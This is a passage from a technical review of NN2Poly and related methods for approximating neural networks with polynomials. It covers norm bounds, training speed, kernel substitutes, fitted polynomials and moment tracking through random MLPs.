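The polynomials and networks also agree closely in the package's two smaller classification examples. Morala and colleagues trained a bounded network to distinguish three species of penguin by bill length, bill depth, flipper length and body mass. The network classified 82 of 83 test penguins correctly, and its third-order polynomials matched its predictions for all 83. The coefficients associate Adelie penguins with short, deep bills and, to a lesser extent, a higher body mass.

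*Classification example using tensorflow* (Morala, 2026) repeats the exercise with three species of iris. The bounded network had two hidden layers of 100 tanh neurons and classified 36 of 38 test flowers correctly. The polynomials predicted the same species as the network for all 38. Because there were so few flowers, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of agreement extends down to 90.75%.

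The bound does not always cause a long delay. The iris network trained for only 200 epochs, or roughly 600 weight updates, whereas the package's regression example had shown almost no improvement after twice as many. The two examples differ in depth and task, and either could explain the discrepancy.

Linear terms dominate in both examples. The largest printed iris coefficient is 7.70, for the effect of petal width on the third species' score. The largest coefficient of any square, cube or interaction is 0.80 in absolute value. A linear classifier might have done equally well, but neither example includes one.

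### Comparison with other explanation methods

Morala and colleagues also applied five established explanation methods to the network that they had trained on 2 − 2x₁ + 5x₂x₃ + 3x₄. Each method handled the irrelevant fifth variable correctly, but none clearly identified the interaction:

| Method | How it works | Result for x₂ and x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSens | examines the slope of the output in each input | strong effect, unclear sign |
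| Gradient × Input | multiplies each slope by the input's value | more varied than for the other variables |
| SHAP | divides each prediction among the variables | a few extreme values |
| LRP | passes the output back through the layers as relevance scores | a few extreme values |
| LIME | fits a simple model around each prediction | very small effect |

NN2Poly has an advantage here because it gives the interaction its own coefficient. The unclear sign from NeuralSens is still accurate, because the slope of 5x₂x₃ in x₂ is 5x₃, which is positive for some examples and negative for others. Finding the interaction with derivatives requires measuring how the slope in x₂ changes with x₃, which the x₂x₃ coefficient in NN2Poly estimates.

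The other results are harder to interpret. LIME, SHAP, LRP and Gradient × Input explain individual predictions, but the researchers compared them using plots that combine absolute values from many predictions. These plots hide the signs, which a user could see in any single prediction. LIME's result still seems to be a real failure, since it gave little weight to the two variables responsible for most of the variation.

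The comparison covers only one network, trained on data generated from a polynomial, which suits NN2Poly. It omits methods designed to detect interactions, as well as ordinary polynomial regression, which would have been another useful baseline. A second-order polynomial in five variables has only 21 coefficients, and there were 375 training examples with very little noise, so a direct fit should have recovered the formula almost exactly. The network would be more useful on data that a low-order polynomial cannot describe, but then a low-order polynomial could not faithfully represent a network that had learned the task.

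### Later work and missing tests

The developers still maintain the software, with a release dated 17 July 2026 (Morala and Ucar, 2026, *Package {nn2poly}*). The package's documentation includes the iris example and the paired comparison, but neither tests the method on a harder real dataset.

*Interpreting the predictions of neural network classification* (2026) applies a related approach to trained classifiers. It treats each coefficient in the Taylor expansion of a network's output as a feature of the inputs and uses the coefficient's size to estimate that feature's influence. The paper argues that this covers every relevant feature because the series converges to the network's output. For a tanh network, the series converges only close enough to the point of expansion, as the chain of three neurons shows.

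None of the NN2Poly experiments varies the limit on the norm. The package fixes it at 1, so users would have to change the code to try another value. But 1 is not necessarily the best choice. A limit of 1.5 would still keep every tanh pre-activation within the radius of convergence of 1.571, and might allow faster learning but make the polynomial less accurate. Higher limits might also work if large pre-activations were rare.

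Covertype would be a good dataset for such a test, because learning nonlinear structure can improve a network's accuracy on it so much. One could train several networks at each limit, including some with no limit, for the same number of updates, then measure their accuracy and how well their polynomials match them. If accuracy rose well above 72% while the polynomials still matched closely, the limit of 1 would be unnecessarily strict. If the match worsened as soon as the networks improved on a linear model, the close match at 71.7% would be of little use.

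## Why bounded networks learn slowly or fit less, and when they do not

A network under an ℓ1 bound can fit its data badly for two reasons. There may be no weights within the bound that compute a good enough function, in which case more training will not help. Alternatively, such weights may exist, but gradient descent does not reach them in the time available. The second explanation is much more likely in the NN2Poly experiments, where the output layer was unconstrained.

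### What the bound rules out

As noted earlier, a cap of 1 on every hidden neuron's ℓ1 norm rules out nothing in a ReLU network with a free output layer. Take a neuron with weights 3 and −2 and a bias of 1, whose norm is 6. Dividing everything by 6 gives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(3x - 2y + 1) = 6\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac{x}{2} - \tfrac{y}{3} + \tfrac{1}{6}\big).$$

The neuron on the right has a norm of exactly 1, and the factor of 6 moves into the next layer. Suppose the next layer computes ReLU(2h + 3), where h is the original neuron's output and h′ is the rescaled output. Since h = 6h′, this equals ReLU(12h′ + 3), or 15 · ReLU(0.8h′ + 0.2), and the neuron inside the ReLU again has a norm of 1. Jiao, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks with applications to regression*, prove more generally that if the product of a ReLU network's layer norms is at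 most K, one can rewrite the network so that every hidden layer has a norm of at most 1 and the output layer has a norm of at most K.

With tanh, the cap prevents a network from representing some functions exactly. For example, no finite sum of tanh neurons with norms of at most 1 equals tanh(3x), because the Taylor series of tanh(3x) around zero converges only for |x| < π/6, while the series for each bounded neuron converges at least for |x| < π/2. But such a sum can approximate tanh(3x) arbitrarily closely over a limited range of inputs, since combinations of tanh neurons with small weights can approximate any power of the inputs, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function. This requires many neurons and very large output weights.

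### When the output layer is bounded too

If the cap also covers the output layer, the network cannot represent even some simple functions. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) shows this for the absolute value function by measuring how much a function's slope varies. This variation is the sum of the sizes of all changes in the slope from left to right, with the slope treated as starting and ending at zero. For |x| the slope goes from 0 to −1, then to 1, then back to 0, so the total is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

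The total for a ReLU network with one input cannot exceed twice the product of its layer norms, for three reasons:

1. A straight line with slope w has a total of 2|w|, so a first-layer neuron with a weight norm of 1 has a total of at most 2.
2. Applying ReLU never increases the total.
3. A weighted sum of functions has a total no larger than the sum of the absolute weights times the largest total among those functions.

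A total of 4 therefore requires a product of at least 2. If the hidden layers have norms of 1, the absolute values of the output weights must add up to at least 2. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) attains this minimum.

The loss of accuracy is large. If the product is at most 1 and the output bias is free, the best approximation of |x| between −1 and 1 is |x|/2 + 1/4, which is off by 0.25 at −1, 0 and 1. Functions that change direction more often are harder to fit. A zigzag of n straight pieces with slopes of 1 and −1 has a total of 2n, so it needs a product of at least n, even though its Lipschitz constant is only 1.

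Huster and colleagues saw signs of this limit in practice. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on images of handwritten digits and penalised the product of the layer norms. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Adding neurons or training longer did little to improve the networks' provable robustness even on the training images, which suggests underfitting.

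### How the bound must grow as the error falls

For more complicated functions, one can ask how large K must be to reach a given accuracy. Jiao and colleagues answer this for ReLU networks with d inputs and target functions of smoothness α, which is roughly the number of derivatives that stay within fixed limits. For the hardest function of that kind, and ignoring constant factors, a large enough network can bring its greatest error down to

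$$K^{-\alpha/(d+1)},$$

and when d is greater than 2α, no network with L hidden layers can do better than

$$(K\sqrt{L})^{-2\alpha/(d-2\alpha)}.$$

The table converts these rates into the factor by which K must grow to halve the error with ten inputs:

| Smoothness α | Growth in K that is enough | Growth in K that is unavoidable at fixed depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 times | 16 times |
| 2 | 45 times | 2.8 times |
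| 4 | 6.7 times | 1.2 times |

The gap between the columns is wide, so the exact K required is uncertain, but it must grow as the target error falls. If K is fixed, adding neurons cannot reduce the error below a certain limit, because the second formula does not depend on width. Adding layers might help, but quadrupling their number lowers this limit only as much as doubling K.

ℓ1 bounds give learning guarantees because they limit how well a network can fit random labels, and the proof of the lower limit uses the same property. The proof divides the input space into small cells and puts a small bump in each, pointing either up or down. To approximate every such function, a network must be able to reproduce any pattern of ups and downs, which is much like fitting random labels. A norm bound restricts that ability, so it also limits how accurately the network can approximate a complicated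 function.

Maiale and colleagues extend the analysis to other activation functions and obtain the same lower limit. Their upper limit on the error adds a term that falls with the network's width to one that falls as 1/K. The 1/K rate looks too fast, because the construction in their proof needs a norm proportional to ε⁻¹⁴ to reach an error of ε for functions of smoothness 1 with ten inputs. Halving the error would therefore multiply the norm by about 16,000.

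Such large norms arise, for example, when their construction builds x² from an activation function σ whose Taylor series contains a term a₂t². Adding σ(wx) and σ(−wx) for a small weight w cancels the odd powers and leaves 2a₂w²x² plus a small remainder. An output weight of 1/(2a₂w²) then restores the scale. A smaller w makes the approximation more accurate but the output weights larger, so halving the error doubles the norm. Tanh has no squared term in its series at zero, so this construction does not apply to it directly, though Maiale and colleagues say their assumptions can be relaxed.

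All these limits concern K, the product that includes the output layer. In NN2Poly the output layer is unconstrained, so K can be as large as the task requires, but gradient descent still has to produce the large output weights.

### Why weak signals delay the non-linear parts

The calculation in this subsection does not come from any of the papers discussed here, so readers may want to check it.

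Suppose that a network has to produce x³ from two tanh neurons without biases, and that x lies between −1 and 1. Let the neurons' weights on x be s/2 and s, so that s is the internal scale. Since tanh(u) is approximately u − u³/3, the linear parts cancel in the combination

$$2\tanh\Big(\frac{sx}{2}\Big) - \tanh(sx) \approx -\frac{s^3x^3}{12} + \frac{s^3x^3}{3} = \frac{s^3x^3}{4}.$$

At s = 0.1, the result is only 0.00025x³. Multiplying it by 4,000 gives x³, so the two output weights have to be 8,000 and −4,000. Adding biases or more neurons does not remove the need for large output weights. Because the third derivative of tanh never exceeds 2 in absolute value, the absolute values of the output weights must add up to at least 3/s³, or 3,000.

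Interactions cost less if the neurons have biases. Four neurons with biases of about 0.66 and weights of ±s on x₁ and x₂ can be combined to give roughly 3.1s²x₁x₂. The largest output weight needed for each kind of term is then:

| Internal scale s | x | x₁x₂ | x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | 8,000 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 130 | 64,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3,250 | 8,000,000 |

A wide layer can use smaller output weights by spreading them across copies of the same neurons. With 100 neurons, a network could use 50 copies of the cubic pair with output weights of 160 and −80, or 25 copies of the interaction group with output weights of about 1.3.

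Small signals also give small gradients. If only the output weights are trained, plain gradient descent reduces the error in each part of the function at a rate that depends on the mean square of the signal carrying it, which is proportional to s² for linear terms, s⁴ for interactions and s⁶ for cubes. Lowering s from 1 to 0.1 therefore slows linear terms by a factor of about 100, interactions by about 10,000 and cubes by about a million. For the pair of neurons above, with s = 0.1 and x spread evenly over its range, the cubic part of the error shrinks about 15 million times more slowly than the linear part.

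Adam avoids much of this slowdown, but it moves each weight by only about the learning rate at each update. At a common learning rate of 0.001, an output weight needs about 1,300 updates to reach 1.3 and 160,000 to reach 160.

Training can also raise the internal scale s. A cap of 1 still allows a neuron to put half its norm on a single input, and raising s from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the weight needed for a given cubic term by a factor of 125. A bounded network may therefore learn the linear parts of a task first, then slowly concentrate its weights, and learn the non-linear parts once its signals are strong enough. This would explain why the error of one bounded NN2Poly network barely moved for about 1,200 updates and then fell. It would also fit the forest-type network, which stayed almost linear. Neither experiment tracked s during training, so other explanations remain possible.

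### Penalties that stop learning altogether

A network trained with a penalty instead of a cap can fail to learn at all, and Park and colleagues found that this failure is abrupt. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, strengthening an ℓ1 or ℓ2 penalty improved accuracy up to a point. Beyond that point, a slightly stronger penalty cut accuracy to 1.0%, the same as guessing. With an ℓ1 penalty, VGG-16 learned at a strength of 0.00005 and failed at 0.00006.

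The cause is the feedback loop described earlier, in which smaller weights produce much smaller gradients. Halving every weight in a network with ten layers of weights shrinks the gradient by a factor of about 2⁹, or 512, but an ℓ1 penalty still pulls on each weight with the same force.

To remedy this, Park and colleagues applied the penalty only when it did not interfere too much with learning. At each step, they measured the share of weights whose gradient kept the same sign after the penalty was added. For strong penalties, this share was about half for about the first two epochs, the level expected by chance, and then rose quickly over the next 20. In most of their experiments they used a simpler rule, leaving the penalty out for the first few epochs and then applying it at full strength. Networks trained this way tolerated strong penalties and became more accurate. They could also be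 compressed by up to 9.9 times without losing accuracy.

The best time to apply a constraint seems to depend on what it does. *Learning in Transformers under Spectral Constraints* finds that in a few of a transformer's weight matrices, the largest singular value grows much faster than the others early in training, which slows learning. Controlling only those matrices, and only during that phase, sped up training with both Muon and AdamW. This intervention targets one excessively large direction in each matrix, whereas a strong penalty pushes all the weights towards zero.

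Park and colleagues left out networks with normalisation layers, which reset the scale of the signals. In such networks, multiplying a weight matrix by a positive number often leaves the output unchanged, which is called scale invariance. When this holds, halving the matrix doubles its gradient, so smaller weights no longer lead to smaller gradients. Most language models have normalisation layers, and several groups have found that fixing the norms of their weights can help training.

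### Fixed norms that speed up training

The clearest example is Hyperball, which Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, add to an existing optimiser such as Adam or Muon. It keeps each weight matrix at its initial Frobenius norm, R, which is the ℓ2 norm of all the matrix's entries taken together. If the optimiser proposes an update u, Hyperball applies

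$$W \leftarrow R\,\frac{W - \eta R\,\hat{u}}{\|W - \eta R\,\hat{u}\|_F}, \qquad \hat{u} = \frac{u}{\|u\|_F}.$$

Before the final rescaling, the update always has length ηR, where R is the matrix's norm, so a learning rate η of 0.01 moves the matrix by about 1% of its norm. Wen and colleagues use this update for the matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers and train the other parameters with ordinary Adam.

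In their comparisons using language models of 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would need 20% to 30% more tokens to reach the same loss as Muon with Hyperball, but only about 10% more to match Muon with ordinary weight decay. Hyperball's advantage grew with the length of training. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

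The benefit varied in size. On a public benchmark that counts training steps, Adam with Hyperball took 4,875 steps to reach a slightly lower loss than AdamW reached in 5,625. Muon took 3,325 steps with or without Hyperball and reached almost the same loss, 3.2782 with it and 3.2790 without.

Fixing the norm need not exclude any function, for much the same reason as with a free output layer. A normalisation layer usually has trainable gains, which multiply its outputs. If the constraint makes the next weight matrix c times smaller, the gains can grow by a factor of c to keep the result the same.

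#### Where the gain comes from

Only the direction of a scale-invariant matrix affects the output, so an update changes the output only by turning the matrix. The same update turns a large matrix less than a small one. Without Hyperball, the matrix norm changes during training, and the turning speed changes with it. Wen and colleagues trained two models with AdamW, keeping the product of learning rate and weight decay the same but doubling the learning rate in one. The loss curves almost coincided, although the measured matrix norms were about twice as large in the model with the higher learning rate.

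Hyperball keeps the turning speed close to the chosen learning rate. Networks trained with it perform slightly worse at first and better later, as the learning rate falls. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, tested whether this came from better update directions or from different step sizes. Adjusting ordinary Muon's learning rate at every step to match Hyperball's turning speed reproduced part of Hyperball's behaviour. They conclude that the main difference is the step size.

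Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransfer*, go further and prove that, for exactly scale-invariant networks, ordinary and Hyperball training can follow identical paths. One has to match the learning rates and rescale the gradients that feed into the optimiser's momentum. They also compared separately tuned runs on a transformer without exact scale invariance:

| Learning rate at the end of training | Muon, final loss | Muon with Hyperball, final loss |
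|---|---|---|
| zero for both | 3.217 | 3.213 |
| 10% of peak for both | 3.238 | 3.238 |
| 10% of peak for Muon, 4.7% with Hyperball | 3.238 | 3.221 |

The last row is the fairer of the two comparisons in which the learning rate ends above zero. Because the weights' norms changed during ordinary training, Muon's effective learning rate fell to an average of 4.7% of its peak, not 10%. When Yuan and colleagues matched ordinary Muon's effective learning rate to that of the Hyperball run, both reached the same loss of 3.221.

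That last result does not prove that the step size explains everything, because their method computed each gradient on this network after rescaling the weights to Hyperball's fixed norm. The network therefore still learned at that norm, even though the stored weights could grow. The exact proof and the experiments of Xiao and colleagues are better evidence that fixing the norm helps mainly by controlling the step size.

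### How tight the bound is matters more

NN2Poly constrains weight norms much more tightly than Hyperball does. Wen and colleagues initialize each neuron's weights with an ℓ2 norm of about 1, as in the earlier Glorot example. With 2,048 inputs and normally distributed weights, the ℓ1 norm is then about 36, while NN2Poly allows at most 1. Hyperball also fixes only the norm of the whole matrix, so some neurons' weights can grow while others shrink.

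Loshchilov (2023), in *Weight Norm Control*, also used a loose target, replacing weight decay with a pull towards a chosen total norm. He trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, with final targets of 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8 times the initial norm. These runs were slower at first but did better later. With the 2.0 target, the final validation loss was 2.884, compared with 2.902 for a weight-decay run that ended at the same norm. In an earlier experiment, a target of 1.8 also beat weight decay. None of his targets was below the starting norm, so the results do not show what a tight limit would do.

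A norm constraint therefore slows learning only when its limit is well below the norms that keep signals at a useful size and nothing in the network restores that size between layers. In a normalised network, the size of the norm hardly matters as long as the step size adjusts to it. A bounded NN2Poly network has no normalisation layers, and its unconstrained output layer can enlarge the final signals but cannot strengthen the non-linear effects inside the hidden layers. Transformers trained under Lipschitz bounds without layer normalisation are a harder test of norm constraints than Hyperball because they, too, lack normalisation.

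The NN2Poly experiments never varied the limit, so this conclusion rests on comparing quite different systems and on the scaling calculation above. If the cap restricts three successive tanh layers whose signals are small, the same calculation suggests that raising it from 1 to the 1.5 considered earlier could make the third layer's signals 1.5³, or about 3.4, times as large. A cubic term in that layer would then need output weights about 38 times smaller.

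## Other approximations: kernels, fitted polynomials and moment tracking

NN2Poly needs a norm bound because a Taylor series at zero is accurate only for small pre-activations. If another approximation worked as well on unconstrained networks, the bound, which slows training, would be unnecessary. One alternative, a kernel method, also relies on an ℓ1 bound, but to limit the amount of data needed for learning. Fitted polynomials and methods that track each layer's averages need no bound, but they rely on assumptions about the inputs or the weights.

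### A substitute learned from data

Instead of a neural network, the improper learner that Zhang and colleagues designed returns a kernel predictor. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two inputs. The predictor adds up a new input's similarities to the n training examples, each multiplied by its own coefficient:

$$f(x) = \alpha_1K(x_1, x) + \dots + \alpha_nK(x_n, x).$$

Finding the coefficients is a convex problem, so it has no bad local minima. The similarity starts as the inner product t of the two inputs, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The method then transforms it once for every hidden layer:

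$$K^{(0)} = t, \qquad K^{(p)} = \frac{1}{2 - K^{(p-1)}}.$$

For inputs with an ℓ2 norm of 1, t runs from −1 for opposite inputs to 1 for identical ones. Over that range, the similarity runs from 0.33 to 1 with one hidden layer and from 0.78 to 1 with four.

This choice of formula makes sense once one expands it:

$$\frac{1}{2-t} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t}{4} + \frac{t^2}{8} + \dots$$

Expanding t² multiplies each product of two entries of one input by the corresponding product for the other, and t³ does the same for products of three. The kernel therefore compares the inputs on products of every order without listing them, so a kernel predictor is in effect a polynomial with infinitely many terms.

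#### Why the number of neurons does not matter

The proof shows that these polynomials include every network within the bound. It gives each polynomial a size, which is the ℓ2 norm of its coefficients after a weighting that makes higher-order terms count for more, and follows this size through the network:

1. A neuron in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs. The size of that sum is the ℓ2 norm of the weights, which is at most L.
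2. The activation function has a series β₀ + β₁u + β₂u² + …, which turns a polynomial of size λ into one whose squared size is at most the sum of 2ʲ⁺¹βⱼ²λ²ʲ over all j.
3. A neuron in the next layer adds up many such polynomials. The absolute values of its weights sum to at most L, so the result is at most L times the size of the largest.

Together, the last two steps turn a size of λ into at most

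$$H(\lambda) = L\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j 2^{j+1}\beta_j^2\lambda^{2j}}.$$

Applying H k times, starting from L, gives F(k, L), the limit for a network with k hidden layers. The number of training examples needed is proportional to F² log(1/δ)/ε², where ε is the allowed excess loss and δ is the allowed chance of failure.

The third step depends on the ℓ1 norm because an ℓ1 bound gives the same limit whether the neuron adds up ten polynomials or ten thousand. Under an ℓ2 bound of L, the absolute values of the weights could sum to L times the square root of the layer's width, so the limit would grow with the number of neurons.

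The first hidden layer's weights have an ℓ2 limit instead, and Zhang and colleagues assume that each input has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1. Scaling every variable to [−1, 1] does not satisfy this assumption, because a vector of 54 entries of 1 or −1 has an ℓ2 norm of 7.3. Dividing the inputs by 7.3 does, but the first-layer weights must then be 7.3 times as large to give the same output.

They also consider sigmoid networks with inputs between −1 and 1 and an ℓ1 limit on every layer, a setting closer to NN2Poly's. The running time then depends on the number of inputs raised to a power that grows with the depth, the required accuracy and L.

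#### How fast the cost grows

For the activation function x², Zhang and colleagues show that F is at most

$$(2L)^{2^{k+1}-1}.$$

Doubling L multiplies this limit by 8 for one hidden layer, 128 for two and 32,768 for three. For other activation functions, the growth can be much faster or stop. The values below come from applying the formula for H with L = 1. They do not appear in the paper, so readers may want to recheck them.

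| Activation | F, one hidden layer | F, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| sigmoid | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| tanh | 3.0 | infinite |
| shifted erf | 32 | about 10²⁷⁴⁷ |

Zhang and colleagues replace the sigmoid with the shifted erf, an S-shaped curve. Its series converges everywhere, but it is four times as steep as the sigmoid at the centre. With one hidden layer and ε = 0.1, the guarantee requires roughly 100,000 examples, ignoring constant factors, and with two hidden layers it is useless in practice.

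For tanh, H is finite only if λ is below about 1.11. The first hidden layer already raises the size to 3.0, although no pre-activation there exceeds 1, because the size of a polynomial is calculated without cancellation between its terms. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for deep tanh networks, even at the norm limit that NN2Poly uses.

For the sigmoid, F stays below 1 at any depth, but it takes little data to match the best of the deep networks because their outputs are nearly constant. As shown earlier, signals in a deep sigmoid network with norms of at most 1 barely change from one input to another. The output layer here has the same limit, so it cannot amplify those small differences.

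Zhang and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no algorithm for learning sigmoid-like or ReLU-like networks can run in time polynomial in L. They build a network whose output is at least 1 if an input meets every one of a list of linear conditions and at most −1 otherwise. Each hidden neuron has weights large enough to act as a switch for one condition. Under the assumption, learning to recognise such combinations of conditions is hard. The network needs an L that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, so an algorithm that ran in time polynomial in L would contradict the assumption.

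#### What the kernel predictor explains

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, with 10,000 training images and three harder versions of the task. The table shows the percentage of test images that each method misclassified:

| Method | Plain | Rotated | Image behind digit | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 9.5 | 46.0 | 28.1 | 66.9 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 5.0 | 14.7 | 28.7 | 63.9 |
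| Kernel for one hidden layer | 3.3 | 9.7 | 22.4 | 53.7 |
| Kernel for four hidden layers | 3.1 | 8.8 | 22.1 | 52.9 |
| LeNet5, a convolutional network | 2.1 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 32.4 |

The kernel beat the ordinary network in every version. However, the researchers straightened the digits for the kernel method, and it is unclear from the paper whether they did so for the other methods. They also limited the predictor's size to 100 instead of calculating F, so the results show that the kernel is useful but do not test the theorem.

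The algorithm cannot explain a trained network, because it learns from examples and does not use a network's weights. Its predictor could match the network's accuracy and still often disagree with it, since two classifiers that each misclassify 5% of images can disagree on up to 10%.

One could instead use a trained network's outputs as the training labels. If that network satisfied the bound, the best network in the class would have a loss of zero, and the theorem would guarantee that the substitute closely matches the trained network on average over the data. But the substitute would still be a long list of coefficients, one for each training image. With one hidden layer, the coefficient of x₁x₂ in the equivalent polynomial is a quarter of the sum of αᵢxᵢ₁xᵢ₂ over the examples. Extracting such terms brings back the problem of reading a polynomial with a very large number of terms.

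### Polynomials fitted over a range of inputs

Unlike a Taylor polynomial, a fitted polynomial spreads its error over a chosen range, which can extend past the Taylor series' radius of convergence. The table compares the two for tanh. The fitted polynomials use Chebyshev polynomials and cover the range from −2 to 2:

| u | tanh(u) | Taylor, order 3 | Fitted, order 3 | Fitted, order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
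| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.409 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.667 | 0.748 | 0.769 |
| 2 | 0.964 | −0.667 | 0.929 | 0.972 |

The fitted cubic is off by at most about 0.05 over the range. It is less accurate than the Taylor cubic near zero, where its slope is 0.84 instead of 1. AMITE's modified Taylor coefficients serve a similar purpose.

A norm bound is no longer essential, but it can still reduce the number of terms needed. On the range from −2 to 2, raising the polynomial's order by two divides the error by about 4.2. On the range from −10 to 10, it divides the error by only about 1.4, so a neuron with large pre-activations needs a polynomial with many more terms.

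Belrose and Rigg fit a polynomial to a whole network with one hidden layer. They assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve extended to many variables, with the same means and covariances as the data. They then derive formulas for the polynomial with the smallest mean squared error. In the linear version, the coefficient of input xᵢ is

$$\beta_i = \sum_j v_j\,w_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g'(u_j)\big],$$

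where wᵢⱼ is the weight of hidden neuron j on that input, vⱼ is the output's weight on the neuron, and the last factor is the average slope of its activation function. The Taylor expansion that Morala and colleagues use depends on the slope at a single point. The difference can be large. For tanh(3x), the slope at zero is 3, but if x has a standard normal distribution, the average slope is about 0.76. The larger number describes what happens near zero and the smaller one the overall trend. An average slope also exists for ReLU, despite its corner.

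#### How well the fit works

Belrose and Rigg trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on the MNIST digits, without a norm bound. Their quadratic polynomials explained over 95% of the variance in its outputs on artificial inputs, which were drawn from a mixture of Gaussians matched to the means and covariances of the ten digit classes.

The figure is high partly because low-order polynomials fit ReLU well. For a single ReLU neuron with no bias and Gaussian inputs, the best straight line explains 73% of the variance and the best quadratic 97%. A result above 95% is therefore not evidence that training produced an unusually simple network, though it does show that a network can be approximated faithfully by a low-order polynomial without any cap on its weights.

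Despite the paper's title, the quadratic in this experiment was only partly in closed form. An image with 784 pixels has 307,720 squares and pairwise products, and their covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries, too many for a single H100 graphics card to hold. Belrose and Rigg therefore calculated a starting polynomial for simpler Gaussian inputs and improved it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. They regard order 2 as the practical limit for exact calculation in large models.

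A person cannot read 307,720 coefficients either, but can view the quadratic part as images. For each class, the quadratic coefficients form a matrix whose eigenvectors are directions in the input, or patterns of pixels, that contribute independently to the score. For the digit 3, the leading pattern came to resemble a 3 during training and was clearest between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps, before the network began to overfit.

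The linear polynomial also predicted which changes to an image would reduce the network's accuracy. Belrose and Rigg edited the test images to remove the ten directions that the polynomial uses. Removing four reduced accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it almost to chance, although people could still recognise the digits. This is stronger evidence than explained variance because it tests the network on altered real images. Removing ten other prominent directions would show how much of this drop is specific to these ten.

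The fit also changed during training. Between 500 and 1,000 steps, the variance that the linear polynomial left unexplained began to rise sharply, while the quadratic's error stayed almost constant until about 4,000 steps. The network seems to have learned mainly linear effects before quadratic ones. The bounded NN2Poly networks may learn effects in the same order, so the bound probably prolongs a sequence that also occurs without it.

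These formulas do not extend directly to deeper networks. A weighted sum of Gaussian inputs is Gaussian, so the pre-activations in the first hidden layer are too. After the activation function, the signals are no longer Gaussian, and analysing a second hidden layer requires some description of their new distribution.

### Following averages through a deep network

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) provide such a description for networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, take the weights of one particular network and estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs. The usual method is to run many random inputs through the network and average the results. They instead calculate the statistics of each layer from those of the layer before. The version that tracks means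 and covariances works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have means of 0, variances of 1 and no correlations.
2. Multiply by the weight matrix W. This changes the means μ to Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ to WΣWᵀ, with no approximation.
3. Treat each pre-activation as Gaussian, and calculate the mean and variance of the activation function's output.
4. Multiply the covariance between each pair of neurons by the average slopes of their two activation functions.
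5. Repeat the last three steps for each further hidden layer, then multiply by the output weights.

In the random ReLU networks they tested, a first-layer pre-activation has mean 0 and variance about 2. The third step then gives an output mean of about 0.56 and a variance of about 0.68.

More accurate versions track higher-order cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The method approximates each neuron's activation function with polynomials fitted to that neuron's mean and variance, instead of a Taylor series at zero.

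At a fixed depth, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width and K is the highest cumulant order used. This holds only because the algorithm treats a neuron's relation to itself separately from its relations to other neurons. Covariances between different neurons shrink as the network widens, so rough formulas are good enough for them, but a neuron's variance stays large enough to need a more accurate one. When Wu and colleagues removed this separate treatment and a related correction, the error stopped falling as width increased.

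#### Results against sampling

The table compares the most efficient versions with sampling on random ReLU networks of width 256. The advantage is the factor by which the method reduces the mean squared error for the same number of arithmetic operations:

| Hidden layers | Advantage over sampling |
|---|---|
| 1 | exact answer |
| 2 | about 1,000 times |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times |
| 8 | lost once K reaches 4 |

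Wu and colleagues averaged these results over five networks and checked them against about 17 billion samples per network. For polynomial activation functions, they also prove that, at a fixed depth, the method can reach a small enough target error n times faster than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its programs often take longer to run than sampling because they are not optimised for the hardware.

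The method also does well on rare events. In one test, the final neurons indicated whether a value exceeded 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually have included no such event.

Depth is the main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with the Kth power of the number of layers, so doubling the depth would multiply the error by eight at K = 3. In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, an entry in an ARC competition, Pepper (2026) tested a related method on networks with 32 layers and a width of 256. Pepper reports an error about four times that of an efficient form of sampling with the same number of operations. The entry is not peer reviewed, and an AI model wrote its text. When Pepper supplied the correct means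 and covariances at every layer, the error fell to about a fifth of that from sampling, so the main problem seems to be the errors that accumulate from layer to layer.

#### Why training breaks the assumptions

In a wide random network, each pre-activation is the sum of many small contributions with unrelated weights, so it is close to Gaussian. Training creates relationships between the weights. For example, a neuron that adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) has the pre-activation |x|, which is never negative. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance is negative about 9% of the time, so under this approximation a later neuron that responds only to negative values would appear to be active sometimes, although it never is.

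More cumulants can describe such a pattern, but a trained network may depend on particular cumulants of high order, and tracking all of them would take far too much computation. ARC suggests giving the algorithm "advice" about which ones matter and updating that advice after every training step, but has not yet shown how to do this.

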